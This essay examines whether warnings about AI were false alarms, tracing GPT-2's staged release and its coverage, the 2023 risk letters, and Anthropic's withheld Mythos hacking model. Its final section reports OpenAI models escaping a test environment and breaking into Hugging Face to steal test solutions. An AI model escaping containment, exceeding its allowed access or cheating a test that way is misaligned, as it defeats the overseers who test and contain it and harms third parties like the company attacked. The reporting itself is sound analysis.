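None of the three developers wrote about mass death or a system beyond human control, so the reply works as well for their models as it does for GPT-2, and a critic would be wrong to count them as failed predictions of doom. But all three models produce text or speech, for which deception is the obvious worry, so we can't infer from them what worries a developer that withholds a model that can break into computers or give advice on biology.

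### A search for failed predictions

AI safety advocates outside the companies might have predicted a catastrophe from some model that later proved harmless. Sarah, a writer who publishes under her first name, looked for such cases in *Are AI safetyists crying wolf?*, an essay she posted on her Substack newsletter on 8 January 2025. The essay, which also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, was partly a response to Kevin Roose's remark a month earlier about a "crying wolf problem".

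Sarah began with people who had made the accusation in public, among them a Forbes contributor, a Substack writer and Roose himself on his podcast. None of them cited a specific prediction of catastrophe that had since failed. The Forbes article pointed to three well-known warnings from 2023: an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, a short statement on the risk of extinction, and an article in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Sarah found that none of the three gave a date for a catastrophe or claimed that the AI of the time posed an immediate danger. Another accusation concerned Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI. In 2023 he predicted AI smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, a forecast that cannot fail before 2043.

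In December 2024 Sarah had also asked on X for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since proved false. Nobody sent her one that met her standard, which she admits was high. The most straightforward case of crying wolf, in her view, involved StopAI, a small protest group. Someone claimed that its website had once warned of sudden extinction from any model above a fairly low threshold of computing power, and had since removed the warning. Sarah could not confirm this, but it would not have surprised her. She also conceded that some advocates had proposed regulating models at unrealistically low thresholds.

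Several people brought up GPT-2. Sarah called this the "most easily countered" set of accusations, because OpenAI had delayed the release over misinformation and other low-level misuse. She thought OpenAI was sensible to study the problem first.

Her appeal on X is weak evidence that no failed predictions exist. It was a single post seen by fewer than 10,000 people, and most of her followers agreed with her, as she acknowledges, so someone with a good counterexample may never have seen it. She was also the only judge of what met her standard. Her review of the published accusations is probably stronger evidence, because a critic who knew of a spectacular failed prediction would have had strong reason to quote it. But she reviewed only a handful of accusations, which she chose herself.

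Under her standard, an advocate could also frighten people for years without ever making a prediction specific enough to fail. Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to say when he expects disaster, which Sarah thinks is either to his credit or a huge cop-out, depending on your point of view. Some people who share her worries dislike this line of defence because it seems to accept that even one unfulfilled warning would be shameful.

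She wrote that if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years at most, meaning by early 2035, it will be fair to say that the AI safety community has cried wolf. This is a decent answer to Barnett and colleagues' complaint about stories that nobody can refute, although she can't speak for the rest of the movement.

### What the reply leaves standing

The reply refutes the literal version of the critics' case but not the track-record version, which already grants that the warning was about misuse. A critic can still say that the misuse did not follow, so the judgement of the three authors who later founded Anthropic should count for a little less. A defender would have to argue that the precaution was reasonable at the time, which is not obvious given Zellers's case for giving researchers access sooner.

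The other withheld models add little to this record. The Grover team's paper called the threat of machine-written disinformation "real and dangerous", but Zellers also wrote that existing generators were not good enough to do significant damage. People were already using other companies' tools to do the kind of harm OpenAI associated with Voice Engine. Microsoft's researchers listed possible misuses of VALL-E 2 but did not predict that any would happen. These cases also don't count against Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI by the time of Voice Engine and did not work on Grover or VALL-E 2.

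Alexander accepts that people who repeatedly give false warnings should sometimes lose trust. He imagines Penny Panic, who says before every election that a Republican victory will bring dictatorship. The danger from a drug grows as the dose rises, but there is no reason to expect the danger of dictatorship to grow with each election. Her failed predictions should therefore reduce trust in her, quickly if she claimed to be 98% sure and slowly if she put the chance at 2%. Warnings about fake text and voices are more like the doctor's warnings about the drug, because the fakes have become much more convincing since 2019. Still, the doctor objected to every dose, including three that were safe, which did not help the patient decide which one to refuse. A developer that withholds a model can do better by saying how likely it thinks the harm is and what evidence would persuade it to release the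 model.

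## How far OpenAI and AI safety advocates invited the confusion

If OpenAI warned in 2019 only of fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam, the idea of doom must have come from somewhere else. Some people blame OpenAI and the AI safety advocates around it for repeatedly discussing a weak text generator and a far more powerful future AI together, which makes it hard to fault the public for failing to separate them. The press may also be to blame, because it turned a hedged announcement into a frightening phrase within about a day.

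### The Charter passage

OpenAI justified withholding GPT-2 partly by quoting its Charter from the year before, where it had written that it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". In the announcement, OpenAI described GPT-2 as "potentially representing the early beginnings of such concerns" and added that these concerns might grow over time.

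The quotation brought the Charter's much bigger subject, artificial general intelligence, into a post about spam. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines with real intelligence* (2018) summed up the Charter as a plan to make machines smarter than people. The phrase "safety and security" is also broad enough to cover both a machine that its makers cannot control and a criminal who misuses one. GPT-2 raised worries only about criminal misuse, but a reader who knew the Charter could reasonably take "early beginnings" to mean a first step towards a machine that its makers could not control.

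OpenAI hedged the sentence with "potentially" and "may", and it never said what the concerns would grow into, which left readers to guess.

OpenAI looked ahead again in November 2019, when it released the full model. Other developers had published larger language models since August, so withholding GPT-2 no longer offered much protection. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its schedule anyway to provide "a test case of a full staged release process", which it hoped would help "developers of future powerful models". It did not describe what those models might do. The future danger it spelled out was misuse. It predicted that machine-written text would become harder to detect as models grew, and that people would be more likely to misuse text generators once the output was more reliable.

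### Practising on a weak model

Both passages rest on what could be called the rehearsal argument, that a laboratory should practise caution on a weak model so that the habit exists when a dangerous one arrives. In 2019 AI researchers expected one another to publish their code and models promptly, and such customs take years to change. If every laboratory waits for a model that could do terrible damage, the first attempt to withhold one will come when failure would be most dangerous, before anyone has agreed on a procedure or rival laboratories have tried to cooperate.

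Eric Zelikman defended OpenAI in The Gradient, calling GPT-2 "a good toy example". He wanted people to discuss "lower-consequence examples" first, so that they would have guidelines ready for the harder ones.

This is not a prediction that GPT-2 will do harm. A school that holds a fire drill isn't predicting a fire either, and no one thinks it was wrong if there isn't one. In fact, the argument works best if GPT-2 is fairly harmless, because mistakes made in practice then do little damage.

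But a school announces its drills, and OpenAI did so only in part. It called its decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong, but it also named four malicious uses and really did withhold the model. Withholding a model for practice looks the same from the outside as withholding it out of fear, so anyone who heard what OpenAI had done, but not why, would naturally assume it was afraid.

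People also tend to ignore drills, so whoever organises one has some reason to make it sound real. Under the heading "Legislation Needs Hype", Zelikman wrote that he would probably have preferred a delay of a fixed number of months if he had believed that lawmakers and researchers would deal with the problem in that time. He did not believe they would, so he saw "much greater pathos" in simply announcing that the model would stay private. Zelikman was a Stanford student and did not speak for OpenAI, but critics who suspect that drama was part of the point have good reason to quote him, since he supported the decision.

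### What OpenAI's staff had in mind

The best inside account of the decision is *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's doctoral thesis at the University of Oxford. Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021, including several people at OpenAI.

The idea of delaying publication was older than GPT-2. In 2018 a group of mostly Oxford and Cambridge academics, with some OpenAI staff, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing their findings for security reasons, and left the question open. Miles Brundage, the lead author, later signed the GPT-2 announcement. One of the report's authors told Shevlane that "talk is cheap" on this subject and that acting was harder.

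A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled that staff spent 2018 playing with GPT-2 and asking people whether "deep fakes for text" were worth worrying about. Most were unsure, but some told him not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. That winter, while generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit in an airport, he realised how good the model had become. When he posted samples for his colleagues, they grew more alarmed.

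The fear of fake news was real, but Cameron said that withholding the model was also "a symbolic thing". He argued that if researchers didn't start changing their publication habits now, "when it will seem like a big joke", they would not be ready in five years, "when it's very important". Another member of the policy team agreed that the decision was partly symbolic.

Competition with Google also mattered. In January 2019, Google researchers published a blog post about a related model and listed generating long, realistic articles among its exciting potential uses. Cameron did not expect Google to hold anything back. He and his colleagues concluded that others would soon start talking about this technology and that OpenAI "should try and frame this".

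These are recollections, and Cameron was speaking after GPT-2 had turned out to be fairly harmless, when it was convenient to remember the decision as preparation for something later. But he can't have made up the idea afterwards, because the announcement already called the decision an experiment and mentioned early beginnings. Expecting changes in publication habits to be very important in five years also implies that they were not very important yet, which would be an odd view for anyone who expected GPT-2 to bring disaster.

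His account also confirms part of what the critics suspect. OpenAI wanted to shape how people talked about text generators, and to do so before Google did. Having set out to do that, OpenAI bears some responsibility for the impression people came away with, even if it was the wrong one.

OpenAI was not well prepared for the discussion it had started, either. In April 2019, two months after the announcement, a colleague "successfully freaked [Cameron] out" by pointing out how little research they had to base their release decisions on. At least one person inside OpenAI seems to have agreed with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had complained about the lack of a rigorous assessment.

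### The student who copied GPT-2

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2. He planned to publish his copy on 1 July unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent around 200 hours on it, using free computing from Google. He told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had already published was about 80% of what he needed.

OpenAI hoped to delay copies of GPT-2, but its warning was one of Leahy's reasons for trying to make one. Leahy thought of himself as a hacker who distrusted authority, and he assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. He said that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into "a myth", something magical and scary, and that "it was much cooler to do something scary".

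Leahy emailed OpenAI, and the next day he had a Skype call with Jack Clark, the head of its policy team, and some of the model's creators. Clark explained the possible misuses in more detail than the announcement had, with examples from Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the harms more seriously after the call, but he still planned to publish.

He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris said he did not think releasing the model would do much direct harm. Making it easier to "generate babbling text" seemed to him a small matter compared with the far more powerful systems to come. He cared instead about the norm OpenAI was trying to establish. He feared that if laboratories felt they had to rush out each system, they would one day rush out a truly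 unsafe one.

This persuaded Leahy completely. He did not want to be remembered as the first person to break the new norm. In his essay *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he wrote that the issue was bigger than GPT-2, because someone would eventually create something truly dangerous and researchers needed shared safety norms before then. He also argued that the community should not penalise people who delay a release over safety concerns, even if those concerns prove wrong.

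Publishing Leahy's copy would have changed almost nothing, because it turned out to be much worse than the real GPT-2 and weaker than even the small version OpenAI had put online in February.

Shlegeris worked on the dangers of superintelligence for a living, and in mid-2019 he was telling people that GPT-2 was not the problem. This is evidence against the idea that AI safety advocates expected doom from the model. But the story also helps explain how GPT-2 became linked with fears of superintelligence. Leahy had not changed his decision after hearing Clark's argument about disinformation, but he did after hearing Shlegeris's argument about superintelligence. If that was typical (it is only one case), people who wanted researchers to be careful with GPT-2 had a good reason to bring up the larger danger. Leahy's essay then mentioned GPT-2 and "something truly dangerous" within a few lines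 of each other.

Leahy's plea not to penalise mistaken caution is hard to accept in full. Researchers won't practise holding models back if people ridicule them whenever nothing happens. But outsiders have to decide how far to trust the next warning, and they can't do that if they ignore how the previous ones turned out. It would be fairer to ask them not to count a rehearsal as a failed warning, but then someone has to tell them clearly which cases were rehearsals.

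Staged release went moderately well as a drill. Shevlane calls it a partial success and estimates that it kept malicious actors from getting a model comparable to the full GPT-2 for four to seven months. Several research groups followed OpenAI's lead and held back their own larger models. Two graduate students at Brown University did not hold theirs back, and neither did a team at the software company Salesforce, which released a model slightly larger than GPT-2 in September 2019. Some of the Salesforce researchers argued that scientists could not be expected to restrain themselves, which Shevlane finds a somewhat circular reason for not showing restraint.

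### How "too dangerous to release" reached the headlines

According to The Next Web, about half of the email that OpenAI sent to selected journalists before the announcement was about GPT-2, and the other half was about the ethics of releasing AI models in general. The outlet thought these were separate stories and that OpenAI had "manipulated the press" by sending them together, whether it meant to or not. Some reporters got to try the full model. The Guardian fed it the opening line of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and published a fake news article that the model generated. Outside researchers didn't have this access, and one of them, Matt Gardner, complained on Twitter that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up".

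The coverage began when the embargo ended on 14 February. Wired reported that the model was "too dangerous to make public". Changelog's *A response to OpenAI's new dangerous text generator* described these words as Wired's interpretation of what OpenAI had said. Cockburn's headline in The Independent followed the next day, and many readers must have taken it for a quotation from OpenAI.

Also on 15 February, the BBC published Lee (2019), *Researchers create 'malicious' writing AI*. OpenAI had written about malicious *applications*, meaning things that people might do with the model, but the headline applied the adjective to the AI itself. Lee's first sentence explained that the worry was about how people might use the technology, though anyone who read only the headline would have thought that researchers had built an AI with bad intentions.

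Extinction came into the coverage mainly through Elon Musk. He had co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it, and was known for his warnings about AI, although he had stepped back from the organisation by then. Gizmodo called OpenAI an "Elon Musk-backed AI Company" in its headline, then wrote in the second paragraph that Musk considers AI the "biggest existential threat" to humanity and that OpenAI's researchers appeared to share his concerns. The rest of the article is about fake news, phishing and harassment. Nothing in it is exactly false, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that OpenAI feared its text generator for Musk's reasons.

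Bailey's *OpenAI Built a Text Generator So Good, It's Considered too Dangerous to Release* repeated a TechCrunch headline of 17 February for readers of a blog about digital scholarship. The phrase "too dangerous to release" was standard by then, but headlines could avoid it. On 18 February, the headline of Walker (2019) in Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, named the actual worry, which was fake news.

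Some coverage went further. According to Arrowsmith Press, a Guardian columnist wrote under the headline "Brace for the Robot Apocalypse?". Arrowsmith also claimed that OpenAI itself had told the technology press that GPT-2 was "too dangerous to make public". The technology site eTeknix reassured its readers that the program did not have "a pathological hatred of humans", presumably because it expected some of them to think of killer robots when they saw the words "AI" and "dangerous".

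Most of these articles explained, usually within a paragraph or two, that the danger was misuse. People who saw only the headlines, as most people do with most news, were probably misled the most.

Specialists who read the announcement itself had little trouble understanding it. Jeremy Howard, who had helped to develop some of the techniques behind such models, responded on 15 February in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He noticed that OpenAI did not claim to be confident that its concern was justified. He himself was sure that people would use the model maliciously, and he thought the most likely culprit was a foreign power with $100,000 or so to spend on a disinformation campaign. He had also told The Verge that machines could now fill the web with plausible prose that would drown out all other speech. Even so, he could not decide whether OpenAI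 should publish, because release would make the misuse happen sooner but secrecy would leave the victims with fewer defences.

Howard, who did not work for OpenAI, gave one of the boldest warnings that week, and it was not about extinction. If GPT-2 counts as a false alarm about disinformation, independent experts like him deserve some of the blame.

Howard also reported that most academics in the field were unimpressed. They saw no great technical advance and suspected OpenAI of keeping the model secret to make it look special. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and a former OpenAI intern, examined this suspicion in *OpenAI's GPT-2*. He called some of the headlines "quite apocalyptic" and wrote that it was hard to know how much control OpenAI had over them. But OpenAI had given journalists access because it wanted stories, and as a non-profit it could expect publicity to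 bring in donations. Lowe believed that OpenAI's concern was sincere, partly because he knew many of the people involved. Other researchers, he wrote, saw OpenAI as a puppet of Musk's ego or as a group obsessed with an "AI singularity" and "bent on fear-mongering". So people associated GPT-2 with doom within days, as much because of what they already thought of OpenAI as because of anything in the announcement.

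Shevlane found that many of these researchers preferred to play down the pace of progress in public, often because they feared losing their funding in a backlash against hype. That motive doesn't make them wrong. One compared overstating what AI can do to running up credit card debt with the public's trust, and another wrote in 2020 that if researchers warned of general AI after every breakthrough, people would stop taking them seriously.

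The two essays in The Gradient were calmer than the news coverage. Hugh Zhang acknowledged that advances in fake voices, text and images might make some people fear "an apocalypse", but he did not expect one. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date, and he thanked it for raising the question of misuse. Zelikman disagreed with him about the decision, but neither accused OpenAI of forecasting a catastrophe, so it was evidently possible to read the announcement correctly in 2019.

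OpenAI tried to correct the story. It said it had withheld GPT-2 because it was not completely sure the model was safe, rather than because it knew the model was dangerous, and that it was more concerned about text generators in general than about this one. On a podcast, its representatives repeated that the release was an experiment in how to publish potentially harmful models responsibly. The Next Web doubted that many members of the public would listen to an hour-long discussion to learn this.

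The Next Web had mocked the panic in February, but in August it published *This AI-powered text generator is the scariest thing I've ever seen*, in which a writer who had tried a larger version of GPT-2 said he was "legitimately terrified for the future of humanity." He explained that it was not a killer robot and that he feared what evil people would do with it, which he thought made it more dangerous than any gun. He understood that the danger came from misuse, but he still wrote about it in the language of human extinction, which OpenAI had not asked him to do.

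When OpenAI published the full model in November, the researcher Delip Rao complained that people had "casually thrown out" the words "too dangerous" without much thought or experiment. He was criticizing OpenAI, which he thought had not spent enough time proving the danger, and Gizmodo repeated his remark from The Verge. His criticism of the decision was fair, but the words came from the press, and nine months later an expert was treating them as OpenAI's own claim. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was more careful about their source and called "too dangerous to release" an overwrought headline.

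### Propaganda and extinction in the same list

Four years later, AI safety advocates were mentioning propaganda and the loss of human control together. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling for a six-month pause. The letter asked whether to let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth, whether to automate away all the jobs, whether to develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace us, and whether to risk losing control of our civilisation.

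These start with something close to OpenAI's worry about GPT-2 and end with something close to the end of human history. No sentence in the letter marks where one kind of danger stops and another starts. Someone who remembered the GPT-2 headlines could easily have taken them for an early part of the same warning. Gary Marcus, who now accuses Anthropic's founders of repeating the GPT-2 alarm, signed the letter.

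Later in 2023, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside published a more systematic account, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, through the Center for AI Safety. It sorts the sources of catastrophe into four groups: malicious use, races between companies or countries to build AI, accidents and carelessness inside organisations, and rogue AIs that escape control. The chapter on malicious use covers persuasive AI and disinformation as well as engineered pandemics. The paper therefore includes the kind of harms that OpenAI listed in 2019 among the paths to catastrophe, though not spam.

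The defence of this arrangement is that misuse and loss of control belong under one heading because both can be catastrophic. A pandemic kills the same number of people whether a terrorist designs the virus with a chatbot's help or an AI system does it unprompted. Many precautions also protect against both, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, guarding its weights against theft and delaying its release. And advocates who left misuse out would be ignoring a fair complaint. In 2016 the AI researcher Ian Goodfellow wrote, in an answer that Shevlane quotes, that discussions of AI safety were too preoccupied with superintelligent machines pursuing the wrong goals. He thought that malicious use by human beings was the most important issue, and that the difference between petty misuse and targeted assassinations was one "of degree, rather than kind".

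This is a good defence of putting bioweapons and rogue AI on the same list. It works less well for propaganda, where an advocate still has to explain how a flood of fake articles grows from a nuisance into a catastrophe. Hendrycks and his co-authors try to explain this, arguing that AI-written persuasion could damage a society's shared sense of reality and its ability to make decisions together. That might be true, but it requires a long chain of events, and a reader could accept their point about pandemics and reject this one. They also discuss malicious use and rogue AI in separate chapters, so a reader of the paper will not confuse them. The letter is more open to the charge, since it puts both dangers in one short paragraph addressed to the general public.

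Combining the dangers also causes problems for advocates. A campaign gains support when people who worry about elections, jobs and extinction can all sign the same letter. But when one of the smaller worries comes to nothing, campaigners can't easily insist that it was never really part of their case. They can still fairly say that the absence of a wave of spam is little evidence about extinction, but they can't be too surprised when other people treat the list as a single prediction.

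All this may help explain why the headlines of February 2019 read differently now, but it can't explain the headlines themselves, which appeared four years before the letter. Before 2023, most people who heard that a company had called its AI "too dangerous" perhaps had no settled idea of what the danger was. By the middle of that year, after the letter and the one-sentence statement about extinction that followed it, many would have had one.

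### Dividing the responsibility

OpenAI deserves blame for an ambiguity it could have avoided. Shlegeris told a student in a private call that the direct harm from GPT-2 would probably be small and that the point was to set a precedent. If OpenAI had said so in its announcement, there would be little to argue about now. It might have hesitated because some of its staff were worried about fake news, and because admitting to a symbolic motive would have invited ridicule. But it could have given both reasons. Instead it quoted a document about superhuman machines, briefed the press before it briefed other AI researchers, and left everyone to guess how much danger it had in mind. One researcher, whose tweet Shevlane quotes, agreed with OpenAI's decision but thought it had explained it badly and "to the wrong audience".

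The press is responsible for the phrase and for attributing it to OpenAI. This was the largest distortion in 2019, because it left out what kind of danger was meant but kept the alarm. Reporters had the correct information, and most printed it below the headline. OpenAI, their source, gained from the attention and did not correct them very forcefully.

AI safety advocates outside OpenAI had little to do with the original misunderstanding. Shlegeris, the clearest example of one who discussed GPT-2 at the time, played the danger down. Advocates contributed to the confusion later, through lists and letters that made it easy to treat any warning about AI as a warning about extinction. Many of them sincerely believe that both kinds of danger could be catastrophic, so it would be unfair to call this deception, but a campaign that depends on public trust should make clear which danger each warning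 is about.

Critics who now cite GPT-2 as a failed prediction of doom can fairly complain about the publicity, the vagueness and the symbolic motive, all of which are on record. Someone who half-remembers a headline from 2019 has made an understandable mistake, but a commentator who uses GPT-2 as evidence has a duty to check the announcement, which is short, public and explicit about what OpenAI feared people would do with the model.

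## Claude Mythos and after: when the stated danger grew

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview also warned about misuse, but its concern was hackers who might attack hospitals and power grids, not the spammers and trolls OpenAI had in mind in 2019. By September 2026 OpenAI was also withholding a model because of how the model itself behaved. The GPT-2 decision may be defensible because OpenAI had only modest misuse in mind, but that defence doesn't automatically cover the later cases.

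### What Anthropic withheld, and why

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 together with Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. A hacker needs to be able to find a vulnerability (a mistake in a program that makes an attack possible) and develop an exploit (a way of using that mistake to crash the program or take it over). According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at both.

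Anthropic wrote that in a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human steering. It described three cases that the programs' maintainers had already fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model had combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

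Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for many unrepaired flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It does not reveal the contents, but once the document is public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed since April. Outsiders could eventually use this to check whether Anthropic had really found what it claimed. OpenAI provided no similar way to check its 2019 list of four malicious uses.

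Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, including some who might be less careful. It wrote that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe", and that attacks of all kinds might become much more frequent and destructive. It estimated that cybercrime already costs around $500 billion a year, and noted that attacks on individual hospitals can put lives at risk. In the announcement, Anthropic did not predict extinction or say it feared that Mythos Preview might attack anyone on its own.

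The phrase "too dangerous to release" isn't in the announcement either, but journalists soon used it again. A photo caption in Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026), for Fortune, presents it as Anthropic's judgement. The paraphrase again leaves out what the danger was, but it is fairer than it was in 2019 because Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

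### From Mythos to Fable

At launch, Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By June it had widened access to several hundred organisations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic could therefore earn money from Mythos Preview while withholding it from the public, whereas OpenAI never sold GPT-2.

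On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. The system automatically sends some requests to a weaker model. On the same day Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. According to deeplearning.ai's *Behold Mythos!*, only Fable 5 has the safety classifiers, which screen requests. Fable 5 was also much cheaper, at $10 and $50 per million tokens.

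OpenAI's 2019 documents are the safest basis for a comparison with GPT-2, because people dispute the company's later account. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Miles Brundage, who had signed the GPT-2 announcement, objected to how a new OpenAI blog post described that launch.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | Claude Mythos Preview (2026) |
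|---|---|---|
| **Harm named** | Fake news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing | Cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure |
| **Evidence shown at the start** | Samples of text and a technical paper; a list of possible misuses without a risk assessment | Three repaired flaws described in detail, hashes for many others, test scores |
| **Access at first** | A much smaller version for everyone; the full model for a few outsiders, including journalists | Eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations |
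| **Reason for the later release** | No strong evidence of misuse, and other developers had published comparable models | New safeguards, on a different model of the same class |

The last row matters most for the charge of crying wolf. When OpenAI published the full GPT-2, it was conceding that withholding the model no longer did much good. Anthropic made no such concession when it released its model in June. It had written in April that it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output, and that it would test those safeguards first on a less risky model. Gary Marcus's complaint that Anthropic "tacked some guardrails on" and then sold the model therefore accurately summarizes the published plan. He can still doubt that two months was long enough, or that the guardrails work.

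The two companies also kept different amounts of control over their models. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, whereas Anthropic kept those of Fable 5. Anthropic could therefore still switch the model off, as it did that same month when the US government restricted foreign access. The versions most capable of hacking stayed restricted. In October Anthropic opened them to qualifying security professionals in three tiers of access, whereas GPT-2 had been open to everyone after nine months.

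By then the US government had joined companies in asking for staged access. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, and to let the government approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Eight months earlier the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. Officials had no model to sell, so marketing doesn't explain their request well, though their worries may have come from the companies' briefings.

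### Was Mythos a false alarm?

To call Mythos a false alarm, a critic has to show that the model could not do what Anthropic claimed, or that it would have done little harm if it had been available to everyone. The lack of a disaster is not enough evidence, because Anthropic never offered the public a version without safeguards.

Outside opinion on the day of the announcement was mixed. Willison (2026), an independent developer with no stake in the scheme, sided with the company in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Marcus quoted one person who suspected hype and objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model.

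The UK government's AI Security Institute was able to test the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls it a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The clearest gain was in simulated attacks that require many steps in the right order. However, as Quinn noted on the technology site Digit, the institute could not tell whether Mythos Preview could do meaningful damage to a well-defended system. Breaking into a vulnerable practice network is impressive, but real targets such as banks have staff who watch for intruders.

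The most thorough review came in June from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities. To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap a little, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead is uncertain, but Epoch AI had no doubt that Mythos Preview was a big jump.

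It was less conclusive about finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities reported by the 21 notable organisations it examined rose after the launch, to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for an enormous search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. That would fit the security company Aisle's claim about smaller models.

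Mythos Preview's results on curl, a program for transferring data, support this suspicion. The maintainers had already run several AI scanners over curl's code, which is among the most closely inspected in the world. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model on par with elite security researchers. The security company Palo Alto Networks said the newest models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

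Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", and that wide access to them would probably force everyone to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had gone further in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), which urges policymakers to treat Mythos, and the trend behind it, as a national security risk that requires urgent action. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that takes risks from AI very seriously, was less certain. He had presented an alarmed video about the model within days of its launch, but when critics objected, he put himself at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*.

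Sceptics' one good piece of evidence about harm is that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, and no catastrophe followed. Epoch AI replied that some of those comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. On harder tests, the version that Anthropic gave its partners was much better than GPT-5.5. The launch therefore offers some reassurance, because it suggests that society can cope with a model a few months less advanced than Mythos Preview, but it doesn't show what would happen if Mythos Preview itself were released.

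In April, Anthropic predicted that cyberattacks would become more frequent and more destructive. Later evidence from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that advises on computer security, supports part of that warning. On 24 November the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones. The agency found these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the ones it had seen.

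The rise doesn't vindicate the decision to withhold Mythos Preview either. The attackers used other models, which fits Anthropic's expectation that the ability would spread but also shows how little one company can achieve by withholding one model. At most, withholding it gives people time, which is useful only if they use it to fix flaws. The surge in reported flaws suggests that they did. It also makes the quiet months after April hard to interpret, because outsiders can't easily tell whether the precaution worked or was unnecessary.

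A critic can fairly argue that Anthropic overstated how far Mythos Preview was ahead of older models at finding flaws. But the model's skill at exploiting flaws was real, and nobody has tested what unrestricted access would have done. GPT-2 was easier to judge because OpenAI eventually released the model it had worried about to everyone, and the wave of fake news did not arrive.

### A break-in at Hugging Face

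The stated danger changed in a different way in July 2026, when NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that two of OpenAI's most capable models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented".

OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and had instructed them to behave like hackers. A flaw in the test environment gave them a way onto the internet. They then in effect cheated on the test by attacking Hugging Face, which, as SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* explains, they targeted because it stored the solutions.

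The press immediately connected the incident with extinction. Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* quotes the Associated Press, which mentioned the director of *The Terminator* and described a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had warned of an existential threat. In 2019, Eric Zelikman had mentioned the *Terminator* films to say that GPT-2 was nothing like them.

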